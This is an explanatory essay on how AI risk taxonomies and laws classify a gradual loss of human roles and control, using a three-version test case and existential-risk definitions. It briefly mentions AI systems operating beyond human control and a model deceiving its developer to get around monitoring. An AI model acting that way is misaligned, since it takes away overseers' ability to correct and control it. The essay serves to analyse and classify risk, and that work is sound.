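# How AI risk taxonomies classify the loss of human dignity, standing and purpose

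## What an AI risk taxonomy does, and a test case

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms artificial intelligence might do into classes. Some taxonomies group harms by cause, some by kind, and some by severity. Governments, companies and researchers use them to decide which dangers to study first and who should deal with them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies.

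The AI dangers that get the closest attention are mostly sudden and deadly. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the leading AI companies typically test their models for abilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of human control. Slower losses are harder to classify. People might survive the spread of AI, and even grow rich from it, but still suffer violations of their dignity (the worth that belongs to every person as such). They might also lose standing, which is the rank and recognition they receive from others, or any role in which somebody needs what they do. None of this would show up in a count of deaths. Whether it counts as a minor harm, a catastrophe or something comparable to extinction depends a good deal on how a taxonomy defines its categories.

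### The vocabulary of risk

Carol Bereuter, a medical translation specialist, came across an AI translation that had changed the Greek letter μ, the sign for "micro", to "milli". The story appears in Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish article that draws on BBC reporting. A milligram is a thousand micrograms, so anyone who followed the translated text would give a thousand times the intended dose.

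The *hazard* is the potential source of harm. In this case it is a system that sometimes gets the unit wrong, used where nobody checks the result. It exists before any patient takes a pill. The *harm* is the injury from the overdose. Chin, who takes these definitions from technical standards, puts an event between the hazard and its consequences. Here the event is a nurse reading the text and measuring out the dose. Spelling out the chain is useful because people can break it at any link, with better software, a second translator or a pharmacist who queries the number.

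The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, defines *risk* as the probability that harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm (the European Commission reproduces the definition on its *Article 3* page). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, has almost the same definition. But according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, which hides the fact that an alarming hazard can carry a small risk if it almost never leads to harm.

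The probability of harm is hard to estimate. Realtid also describes a study by John Zimmerman, whose non-profit organisation translates Wikipedia articles with AI assistance. Across 119 articles, people changed 27% of the AI text before publication. Three in four corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. To estimate the probability of harm from these error rates, we would also need to know how many errors reviewers miss and how often people act on them.

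*Severity* is how bad the harm is for those it reaches. *Scope* is how far the harm spreads, whether to one patient or to everyone who receives a leaflet printed from the same file. *Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo it. A hospital can reprint a leaflet in a day, but it cannot bring back a patient who has died. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists eleven such dimensions, based on an analysis of over 30 frameworks and laws. They include whether a harm is tangible and whether it happens once or accumulates. The paper, written for the OECD (an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries), uses "scope" more narrowly, for the type of entity harmed, and treats geographic scale separately.

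The legal definition has room for only two factors. Anyone applying it must therefore fold scope and reversibility into severity or leave them out, and the arithmetic of the folding matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule by which one AI developer scores hazards from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

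The last bracket grows as a hazard becomes harder to detect and predict. Suppose frequency runs from 1 to 4 and every other term from 0.5 to 2, illustrative values that reproduce the stated range. A frequent, permanent harm that strikes instantly and without warning scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. If the same harm arrives gradually, it scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 40. The discount makes sense for an engineer because a slow failure leaves time to react, but it makes less sense if nobody uses that time.

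### One translator, sorted three ways

Sarah Michele, from Machynlleth in Wales, worked for 15 years as a translator and interpreter of German and Indonesian. Ten years ago she also took a job with Google, helping to improve its language models. When she spoke to her local paper, Cambrian News, for *The human touch*, her last translation job had been three months earlier. Her work had become correcting AI translations for significantly lower pay, and she was looking to retrain.

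Her trade as a whole is under pressure, though the evidence is uneven. *AI's Improved Accuracy Squeezes Translation Industry in Japan* reports that the combined profits of 100 Japanese translation companies fell by 70.7% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025. Their sales fell by only 9.7%, so customers evidently still buy translations. In Europe, 37% of the 1,785 literary translators who answered a survey in January 2026 had considered leaving the profession, according to Solym (2026) in *Face à l'IA, 37 % des traducteurs littéraires interrogés envisageraient de changer*. The respondents were volunteers, so worried translators may be overrepresented.

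Michele's loss can be classified first by its cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, in which people set out to do harm; misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended; and systemic risks, which emerge as AI spreads through economies and institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar division but replaces misalignment with a broader class, "malfunctions". The same translation program can produce harms in two of these classes. The thousandfold dose is a malfunction, whereas Michele's loss is systemic, because nobody meant to hurt her and the loss comes from software that works well enough to sell.

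Sorting the case by kind of harm is less straightforward. Lost fees are an economic harm, and any distress that follows is a psychological one. Perset and Aranda also list physical, reputational and environmental harm, and harm to the public interest and to human rights. None of these types quite captures the central fact that customers no longer want the work she spent 15 years doing. The repository of Slattery and colleagues, however, does have a class for the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

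There is some reason to think that more than income is at stake. Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, describe a concern that translators will be reduced to mechanical correction and lose ownership of their texts and their professional identity, though they add that practitioners respond in different ways. In the European survey, about a third of respondents had received offers to correct machine translations, and of those who had, 67.3% refused. But according to Solym, the translators' association behind the survey cites tight deadlines and low rates for such work as well as the lack of recognition, so it is unclear how far the refusals reflect a loss of role rather than poor terms.

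Perset and Aranda propose a scale of severity that rises from an incident to a serious incident to a disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Since they count financial harm as a harm to property, one translator's lost commissions might qualify as an incident, though nowhere near a disaster. But they also accept that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, so the severity depends on whether we assess one translator, the whole profession, or everybody who works. So far the damage looks concentrated in some occupations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, cites a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation after the release of ChatGPT, but also national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

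### What depends on the class

How a risk is classified affects what people measure. Chin matches each feature of a risk to suitable countermeasures: customer identity checks for deliberate misuse, capability tests for dangers that come from what a model can do, and analysis of whole systems for causes that interact in complicated ways. A capability test before release would not reveal Michele's loss as a fault, because the better the model translates, the better it does on the test. Her loss would appear in figures on commissions, hiring and pay, which somebody has to collect after the product is on the market.

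A list of harms also limits what experts can report. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks on a scale that covered ten areas of harm and had five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. None of the ten areas directly covered harm to AI systems, so an expert who worried about such harm had no obvious place to record it. An expert who worried about a loss of purpose would have the same problem with any scale that didn't list it.

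Responsibility also depends on the class of risk. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud is to blame for it, and a company whose product confuses micrograms with milligrams can at least be asked to account for the error. Grey and Segerie argue that responsibility for systemic risks is spread over so many actors that the usual ways of holding people to account no longer fit. If a developer sells a good translation program, an agency buys it, and the agency's clients like the lower price, each of them has done something lawful and fairly small.

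The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, as *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* sets out. It prohibits the first, tightly regulates the second, or high-risk, tier, requires transparency in the third and leaves the last largely alone. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions spam filters and customer service chatbots among the applications that face few duties or none. The tiers depend on how AI is used, so a translation tool would not move up a tier merely because translators had run out of work.

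The term "systemic risk" has two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that come from the wide deployment of AI across society, with effects on the labour market as a leading example. The AI Act uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The code of practice for such models lists four, according to Chin: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Michele's loss is a plain case of systemic risk in the first sense, but it is not among these four. A legislator who hears experts call job losses a systemic risk could easily conclude, wrongly, that the European rules on systemic risk already deal with them.

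### The test case

Michele can retrain because some work still needs a person. Suppose that no such work remained, for her or for anyone else.

All of humanity lives in health and comfort. Everyone has a secure income, and every adult can vote. But people aren't needed for work, research, art or public office, because AI systems do all of it better and nothing would get worse if people stopped. People know this. They may still paint, study or sit on committees, as people still run races in a world with cars. Nobody planned this arrangement. It grew over many years out of lawful decisions that each seemed sensible at the time.

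In version A, people can reverse the situation within a generation. Enough of them still have the skills, or can learn them from those who do. Society can depend on human work again without giving up its health or comfort.

In version B the situation is permanent, though humans keep political control. Elections decide what governments do, and AI systems carry out the decisions. Voters can change the tax rate or the school day, but they cannot make themselves needed, because people have lost the skills, and running the farms and hospitals without AI would destroy the comfort the case assumes. A parliament could reserve jobs for humans by law, but everyone would know that the jobs were make-work.

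In version C the situation is permanent and humans have also lost control. People still vote, but the results no longer change what the AI systems do. This matches the definition of a loss of control scenario in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Such a scenario can happen without a machine revolt. The report uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases caused by over-reliance on AI.

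| Version | Can needed roles return? | Do humans keep political control? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, within a generation | Yes |
| B | No | Yes |
| C | No | No |

Everything else stays fixed: the number of people, their health and income, their right to vote, the slow, lawful way the change happens, and their knowledge that nobody needs them. The scope is the widest possible because the case covers all of humanity. Probability doesn't matter here, since the question is how to classify the outcome if it happens. The case doesn't specify whether people are happy, because if it described them as miserable, it would be hard to tell whether a verdict rested on the misery or on the lost roles.

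Versions A and B differ only in whether the loss is permanent, and versions B and C only in who has control. Someone who finds C terrible but B merely sad is therefore objecting mainly to the loss of control, while someone who finds B nearly as bad as C must think permanent uselessness is itself a grave harm.

One difficulty with version B is that if votes still count, voters would seem to have at least one job that needs them. This is not a contradiction, because "needed" here means only that the result would be worse without the person's contribution. Citizens in version B have authority, and their decisions are binding because they are the citizens' own, even where an AI system would have decided better. People can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether holding that authority is already a meaningful role.

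## Which permanent losses count as existential

An existential risk is, roughly, a risk to humanity's whole future. Extinction is the obvious example, but most writers on the subject also include some outcomes in which people survive. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias in its definition, then uses "existential risk" interchangeably with "extinction risk". This is reasonable shorthand in a paper about extinction, but it leaves out versions B and C of the test case, in which humanity survives in good health and nobody needs anything people do.

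Version A does not count as existential under the main definitions, because they all require a lasting loss and people in this version recover their roles within a generation. Whether B and C count depends on what a definition requires to be lost, and how much of it.

### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by their scope and their severity, which the paper calls intensity.

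| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. Even a severe harm can be endurable, such as a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. Bostrom defines a terminal harm as one that either annihilates its victims or permanently cripples them, leaving them far less chance of living the life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison and permanent enslavement are both terminal in this sense, even if the victims survive.

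Version A is global and endurable. Version B is also global, but it is unclear whether it is endurable or terminal. People cannot get their roles back, yet they may well cope, as many retired people do. Whether the loss cripples them depends on what they aspire to. A surgeon who lived through the change and wanted to save lives has permanently lost the chance to do so, while a child born fifty years later may never have wanted to. Under a literal reading of the grid, version B could be terminal for the first generation and endurable for the third, even though the arrangement had not changed.

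Bostrom formally defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't mention aspirations. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers Bostrom's 2013 rewording probably the most cited definition of all. It covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because of the word "desirable", nobody can apply this version without some view of what makes a future good.

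The 2002 paper divides existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster kills everyone. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never reaches what Bostrom calls posthumanity, roughly a civilisation that technology has carried far beyond present human limits. In a "shriek", such a civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation arises but changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have gone or almost gone. The corresponding classes of 2013 are called human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination.

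Version B fits none of these categories neatly. It resembles Bostrom's example of a crunch, the comfortable and tightly managed society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, but that society counts as a crunch because its government has stopped progress. In version B, AI systems may go on curing diseases and settling planets while people watch. The slow onset resembles a whimper, but a whimper requires the loss of almost everything of value, and in version B people keep their health and comfort. The remaining category is flawed realisation, and Bostrom concedes that we cannot tell which futures belong there unless we know what is desirable.

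Version C has a stronger claim to count as existential. Voters in version B could still decide to explore space, redesign their cities or raise their children differently, so many futures remain open to them. People in version C have lost that choice too. If "potential" means what people could still make of their future, version C curtails it far more than version B does.

Some critics think the bar is too high. *Endgame Philosophy* argues that genocide threatens the whole species because its perpetrators try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human, whereas Bostrom's grid treats it as a local harm. By the critics' reasoning, version B would qualify, since it permanently ends the way of life of working doctors and scientists. But many other losses would qualify too. The death of a language also ends a way of being human, and a category that included every such loss would no longer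 separate dangers to the whole future from dangers to part of it.

### Dystopias that people want

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

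Only the last could describe version B, and "terrible" is an odd word for a place where everyone is healthy and has a secure income. The description fits better if "little value" means little compared with the best future humanity could have had. Whether version B qualifies then depends on how much better that future would be.

Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Some people want an enforced dystopia, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while nobody wants an undesired one. The entry's example of an undesired dystopia comes from the writer Scott Alexander, who imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate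 the system, but none dares to be the first to stop.

Version B could be a milder case of the same trap. Each parent might prefer a world that needed human doctors, but still reasonably take a sick child to an AI doctor because it is better.

People in version B might instead like their lives. A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants favour, and Ord's examples include worlds that never recognise some important harm or injustice. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that such a world may involve no sudden rise in deaths or economic damage, so a threshold set in lives or money would miss it, and its inhabitants might never notice that anything had gone wrong. Contentment would therefore not prove that people had lost nothing. But anyone who wants to overrule several billion contented people needs a better reason than a personal preference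 for work.

Under classical utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is its total happiness minus its total suffering. The EA Forum entry notes that, on this theory, even a world in which everyone lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might count as a dystopia if it lasted for ever, because so much more happiness was attainable. Version B could be existential for that reason, but so could an equally comfortable world in which everyone was needed in their job. The existential loss in both cases would be the missing happiness, so classifying Version B this way would not support the claim that losing needed roles is itself an existential loss.

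### How much of the future has to go

Greaves thinks "potential" is the wrong thing to measure if it means the best future that remains possible, because that ignores how likely good and bad futures are. Suppose a totalitarian government takes over the world and has about a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. The takeover looks like an existential catastrophe if anything does, but it hasn't reduced potential in this sense, because the 1% chance of overthrowing the regime keeps the best future possible.

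Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value. Expected value is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. To measure the fraction, Greaves compares the loss with what immediate, painless extinction would cost:

V − V(event) > α × (V − V(extinction))

V is the expected value of the future before we suppose that the event happens. V(event) and V(extinction) are the expected values if the event or extinction happens, and α is the threshold. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says 50% would also be reasonable. Most of the argument concerns welfare, but Greaves allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of another kind of value could count too. Version B does not change welfare, so it can count as existential only under that footnote.

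The following numbers are illustrative. Let extinction be worth 0 and the expected future 100. Suppose that futures are valuable for their welfare, their achievements and their relationships, and that the values simply add up. One theory cares mostly about welfare, the other mostly about achievement. Version B removes 90% of achievement and nothing else. (It doesn't remove all of it because people still paint, study and run races.)

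| | Welfare-centred theory | Achievement-centred theory |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 70 → 70 | 20 → 20 |
| Achievement | 10 → 1 | 65 → 6.5 |
| Relationships | 20 → 20 | 15 → 15 |
| Total | 100 → 91 | 100 → 41.5 |
| Share lost | 9% | 58.5% |

With a threshold of 50%, version B is an existential catastrophe on the achievement-centred theory but falls far short of one on the other theory. With a threshold of 90%, it isn't one on either. Version B removes nine tenths of achievement, so the total loss exceeds 50% only if achievement makes up more than 55.6% of all value. That is a demanding assumption, because it means achievement matters more than happiness, health, love and friendship combined.

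The example may be unfair to version B's critics. It takes away people's roles in work, research, art and public office but doesn't mention their families, though friendship and family life may also depend on being needed. If half the value of relationships were also lost, the losses would rise to 19% and 66%.

The other problem is adding the three values together. Comfort may matter partly because of what it allows people to do, in which case a comfortable life with nothing accomplished is worth less than the sum. If we instead multiply the values, starting each at 1, then cutting achievement alone to a tenth cuts the value of the whole future to a tenth, a 90% loss that is right at the stricter threshold.

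Version B fares better if entering it also ends the danger of extinction. Suppose the original 100 was an average of a 20% chance of early extinction, worth 0, and an 80% chance of a future worth 125. Without the extinction risk, the achievement-centred theory would value version B at 41.5% of 125, or about 51.9. The loss would then be 48.1%, so version B would no longer count as existential, even though people would have lost exactly the same roles. This is a reasonable way to compare whole futures, but the figure does not measure how much the loss matters to those who suffer it.

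### Losing control and keeping the comfort

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) do not use such arithmetic. According to Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, they use "existential risk" to mean the risk that humanity does not survive, and they count "extinction, near-extinction, and loss of autonomy" as failures to survive. By this definition, Version C is existential even if people are comfortable. Version B is not existential if autonomy means only collective self-government, but the answer is less clear if autonomy also includes each person's ability to shape their own life.

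*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes between forms of disempowerment. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans no longer influence how civilisation develops, which is exactly what version C describes. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, which includes getting food and shelter, forming social ties and making their lives meaningful. Version B might be a partial case of incapacitation if a meaningful life requires being needed. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.

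On one philosophical account, having the power to control someone is enough to dominate them, even without using it. The citizens of version B rely on AI systems for their farms and hospitals. If those systems could overturn an election but never do, the citizens are already dominated on this account. Version B therefore stays distinct from C only if something reliably keeps the systems under the voters' authority. Bales does not try to settle how bad each kind of disempowerment is, but remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's.

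Under the expected-value definition, the loss in version C is surprisingly only 9% on the welfare-centred theory, the same as in B, because the test case fixes health and comfort at the same level in both. This result depends on the stipulation that nothing bad will follow from losing control, but much of the fear of losing control is presumably a fear of what might follow. Bales notes that disenfranchisement removes a protection against extinction, because people who want humanity to continue now make many of the decisions. If we drop the stipulation and suppose that losing control brings a 50% chance of early extinction, version C is worth 45.5 on the welfare-centred theory. The loss is then 54.5%, which passes the lower threshold.

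| Definition | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: permanent and drastic loss of potential | No | Only if needed roles are a large part of what is desirable | More likely, because people can no longer choose a better future |
| Ord: unrecoverable dystopia | No | Only if little attainable value remains | The same test, with self-government among the losses |
| Greaves: permanent loss of much expected value | No | Depends on the theory of value | As B, unless control has value in itself or its loss endangers the rest |
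| Cappelen and colleagues: humanity does not survive | No | No, if autonomy means self-government | Yes |

### Who "humanity" is

All these verdicts assume that the AI systems are not part of humanity, but some of the definitions might include them. Greaves uses "humanity" as shorthand for intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, and Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Sauchelli asks what would follow if some AI systems were among "us". If the systems in version B were, humanity would still be doing its own research and running its own hospitals. The 58.5 points of value counted as missing would not be lost, because the achievements would have passed from some members of humanity to others.

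Whether an AI system could be one of us depends on what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, so an AI system without a biological body can't be one of us. Animalists can extend the view to cover whatever species humans evolve into. But Sauchelli describes a case in which people have to replace everything except their brains and nerves with artificial parts to survive a ruined environment. Even if the operation worked, this form of animalism would imply that they had gone extinct. Many people who worry about existential risk would disagree that this was extinction.

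On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind that persists through some continuity of memories, intentions, character and consciousness. A body that machines keep alive after all thought and experience have ceased is no longer one of us. An AI system might count as one of us on this approach. The approach would exclude AI systems if consciousness requires living tissue, but one with the right kind of mental life could belong if functionalism is true, meaning that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than by the material it runs on.

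Sauchelli explores this possibility but doubts that present AI systems qualify, because it is unclear whether consciousness of the relevant kind can exist in digital form. The test case doesn't specify whether its AI systems are conscious. If they aren't, only humans can enjoy the AI systems' discoveries.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns would exclude the machines by definition. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies go on achieving things. Sauchelli is unpersuaded, because feeling this kinship is alone too weak a reason to prefer one policy to another.

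That reply has some force against a preference for human bodies as such. It is less convincing about lost roles, since people often care who does a thing as well as whether it gets done. A father who learns that his children would do better with somebody else has lost something, even if that person is human. If the work of Sarah Michele, the translator in Wales, had gone to younger human translators, humanity would have lost nothing, but she would still be looking to retrain. Counting AI systems as part of humanity could turn version B from a loss to humanity into a transfer within it, but the people who lost their roles would be no better off.

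The boundary of humanity matters less than it seems to under the expected-value definition. Greaves counts everything valuable that would disappear if humanity died out now, including effects on the welfare of other beings. The happiness of AI systems that people later built would therefore count, whether or not those systems were "us". If they were numerous and happy enough, version B could be worth more than the original 100. Someone who counted only human lives would reject that sum, but would need a reason for ignoring the rest. Sauchelli accepts that AI systems might deserve moral recognition without being part of humanity, as some animals do.

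### Knowing that a loss is permanent

The test case defines versions B and C as permanent, but people living in such a society would not know this. They might hope they were in version A and that a determined generation could relearn medicine and farming.

Greaves considers a definition under which an event is an existential catastrophe only if it actually destroys most of the future's value. Under this definition, nobody could be sure in advance that an event qualified. If a dictatorship that looked permanent fell after thirty years, it would have been wrong to call it an existential catastrophe. It could still have been an existential *risk*, which only requires a chance of the outcome. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk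 at the time, given what people knew.

A definition based on expected value includes this uncertainty. On the achievement-centred theory, if q is the chance, on the available evidence, that needed roles will return within a generation, the expected loss is (1 − q) × 58.5%, ignoring the losses of that one generation. This exceeds 50% only when q is below about 14.5%. Classifying the loss as existential therefore requires more than 85% confidence that it is permanent. That is less than proof, but it is very high confidence for a forecast about what people will be able to do for the rest of history. Observers with different evidence may also classify the same event differently, which Greaves accepts.

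Evidence that a loss is permanent can arrive long after the loss itself. In version B, a census might find that the last people able to run a hospital without AI have died. Anyone who read it would expect a much worse future, so a careless definition would count the publication of the census as an existential catastrophe. Greaves discusses a similar case, in which the subjects of a dictatorship don't know that it can no longer be overthrown, and solves the problem with counterfactual imaging. In this method, we consider what would be different if an event were made to happen and everything before it stayed the same, rather than what we would infer from learning that it had happened. Publishing the census destroys no skills, so the catastrophe was the earlier loss of those skills, which may have happened while everyone rationally expected a recovery.

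A government that waited for proof that a loss was permanent would act too late, because the proof would be that recovery had become impossible. Bostrom similarly says that whimpers may take a very long time, but that early choices may determine whether they happen, and that the only practical way to avoid one may be to stop it from starting. However, almost any lasting change could be the start of a permanent loss, and a society that blocked all such changes would do itself serious harm.

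Keeping recovery possible is a less drastic option. In the example, raising q from 10% to 20% reduces the expected loss from about 52.7% to 46.8%, below the threshold. Training a reserve of doctors and farmers who could work without AI might raise q that much, and it would also give a few people work that others need.

Version B is also hard to classify because the definition requires an *event*, while version B grows out of many lawful decisions. Each might remove a fraction of one percent of the future's value, which is far below the threshold. The same difficulty arises for accumulative risk, which builds up from many smaller harms, and for gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence. But an event need not be quick. Greaves lists the industrial revolution among the plausible candidates for an existential *eucatastrophe*, an event that raises the expected value of the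 future about as much as an existential catastrophe would lower it. If several generations of inventions and investments can count as one event, several generations of handing over work presumably could too.

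## How catastrophic harm is measured and graded

A risk is catastrophic if it would do great harm, even if people later recovered, and existential if humanity could never recover what it lost. The Second World War was a catastrophe that killed tens of millions of people, but it did not destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

An event that kills everyone is both existential and catastrophic, since it also kills a million people. But the loss of people's roles can be existential without reaching any catastrophic threshold that counts only deaths and money. In Version B of the test case, people are permanently unneeded, which can count as existential on some theories of value, but nobody dies or becomes poorer.

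The thresholds for catastrophic harm vary enormously. California and New York start at just over 50 people killed or seriously injured. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* starts at a million deaths, and it cites a forecasting study that started at 800 million. Forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, while the survey's experts gave most AI risks at least a 10% chance of reaching their own, lower threshold. Some of that gap comes from defining catastrophe differently, though forecasters and AI specialists may well also disagree about the risks themselves.

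### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 is a law on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident.

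The model must also have done one of three things, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026): given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, engaged in specified criminal conduct without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists exclusions that include risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity of the federal government.

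New York now defines "catastrophic risk" the same way California does, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms. An amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced an earlier term with this one. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

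If 20,000 translators each lost $20,000 a year for three years, their combined loss of $1.2 billion would exceed the threshold but still not meet the definition. Future earnings are not obviously property, no single incident caused the loss, and the translation software did none of the things the definition lists. The single-incident rule can exclude deaths too. If a model contributed to 30 unconnected accidents that killed 40 people each, the 1,200 deaths would not count because no single accident would meet the threshold for deaths.

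Such a rule is sensible because investigators can date an incident, reconstruct it and ask whether a particular model contributed. This would be much harder for a change that took twenty years and involved thousands of companies. But the rule makes the definition a poor measure of total harm, and it excludes all three versions of the test case, since each grows out of many lawful decisions.

Version C, in which humans have permanently lost control, comes closest to qualifying because evading human control is on the list, although a passive loss of control would not involve a model evading anyone. Version C still fails because nobody dies, is injured or loses property. The RAISE Act also requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists a loss of control among them only if it causes death or bodily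 injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is defined by the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### Thresholds that companies set

The leading developers have written their own definitions, mostly with higher numbers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gives thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and adds that an AI model must have caused the harm directly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 names capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or undermining human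 control, but doesn't set a number of deaths or dollars.

None of the three requires a single incident. OpenAI's "economic damage" is also broader than California's "property", so a large enough collapse in earnings might qualify. For the risks it tracks, OpenAI further requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Versions B and C meet this requirement because nothing can bring the lost roles back, but version A does not. All three versions still fall short of the size threshold, because the test case holds health and income steady.

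| Text | Size of harm | Single incident? | Versions A and B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | Yes | Outside | Outside, though evading control is a listed act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No, but instantaneous or irremediable | Outside | Outside, because no one is hurt or poorer |
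| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | No, but a model must be the direct cause | Outside | Outside, for the same reason |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Severe harm", without a figure | No | Outside | Relevant only if AI systems actively undermine human control |

A company has good reason to set thresholds for harms it can test for before release, and it cannot test for people losing their roles. The thresholds therefore show which disasters a developer has committed to look for, but they are weak evidence of which losses would be worst.

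### A survey of 272 experts

The survey covers more kinds of harm than these laws and policies do. The researchers recruited 272 experts in AI risk from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

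Each expert judged severity only for risks within their expertise, so the number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five grades of harm, according to how likely they thought each grade was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

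The grades run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so a set of percentages can be turned into an average. One expert on discrimination gave 70% to substantial harm, which is grade 3, and 30% to severe harm, which is grade 4. The average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, even though this expert saw no chance of a catastrophe. These were the five highest averages across the panel:

| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
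|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The first three risks have the same average but different chances of catastrophe, because the average also rises when experts expect a lot of middling harm. The average also counts every step between grades as one point, even though a step from grade 3 to grade 4 can mean going from dozens of casualties to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

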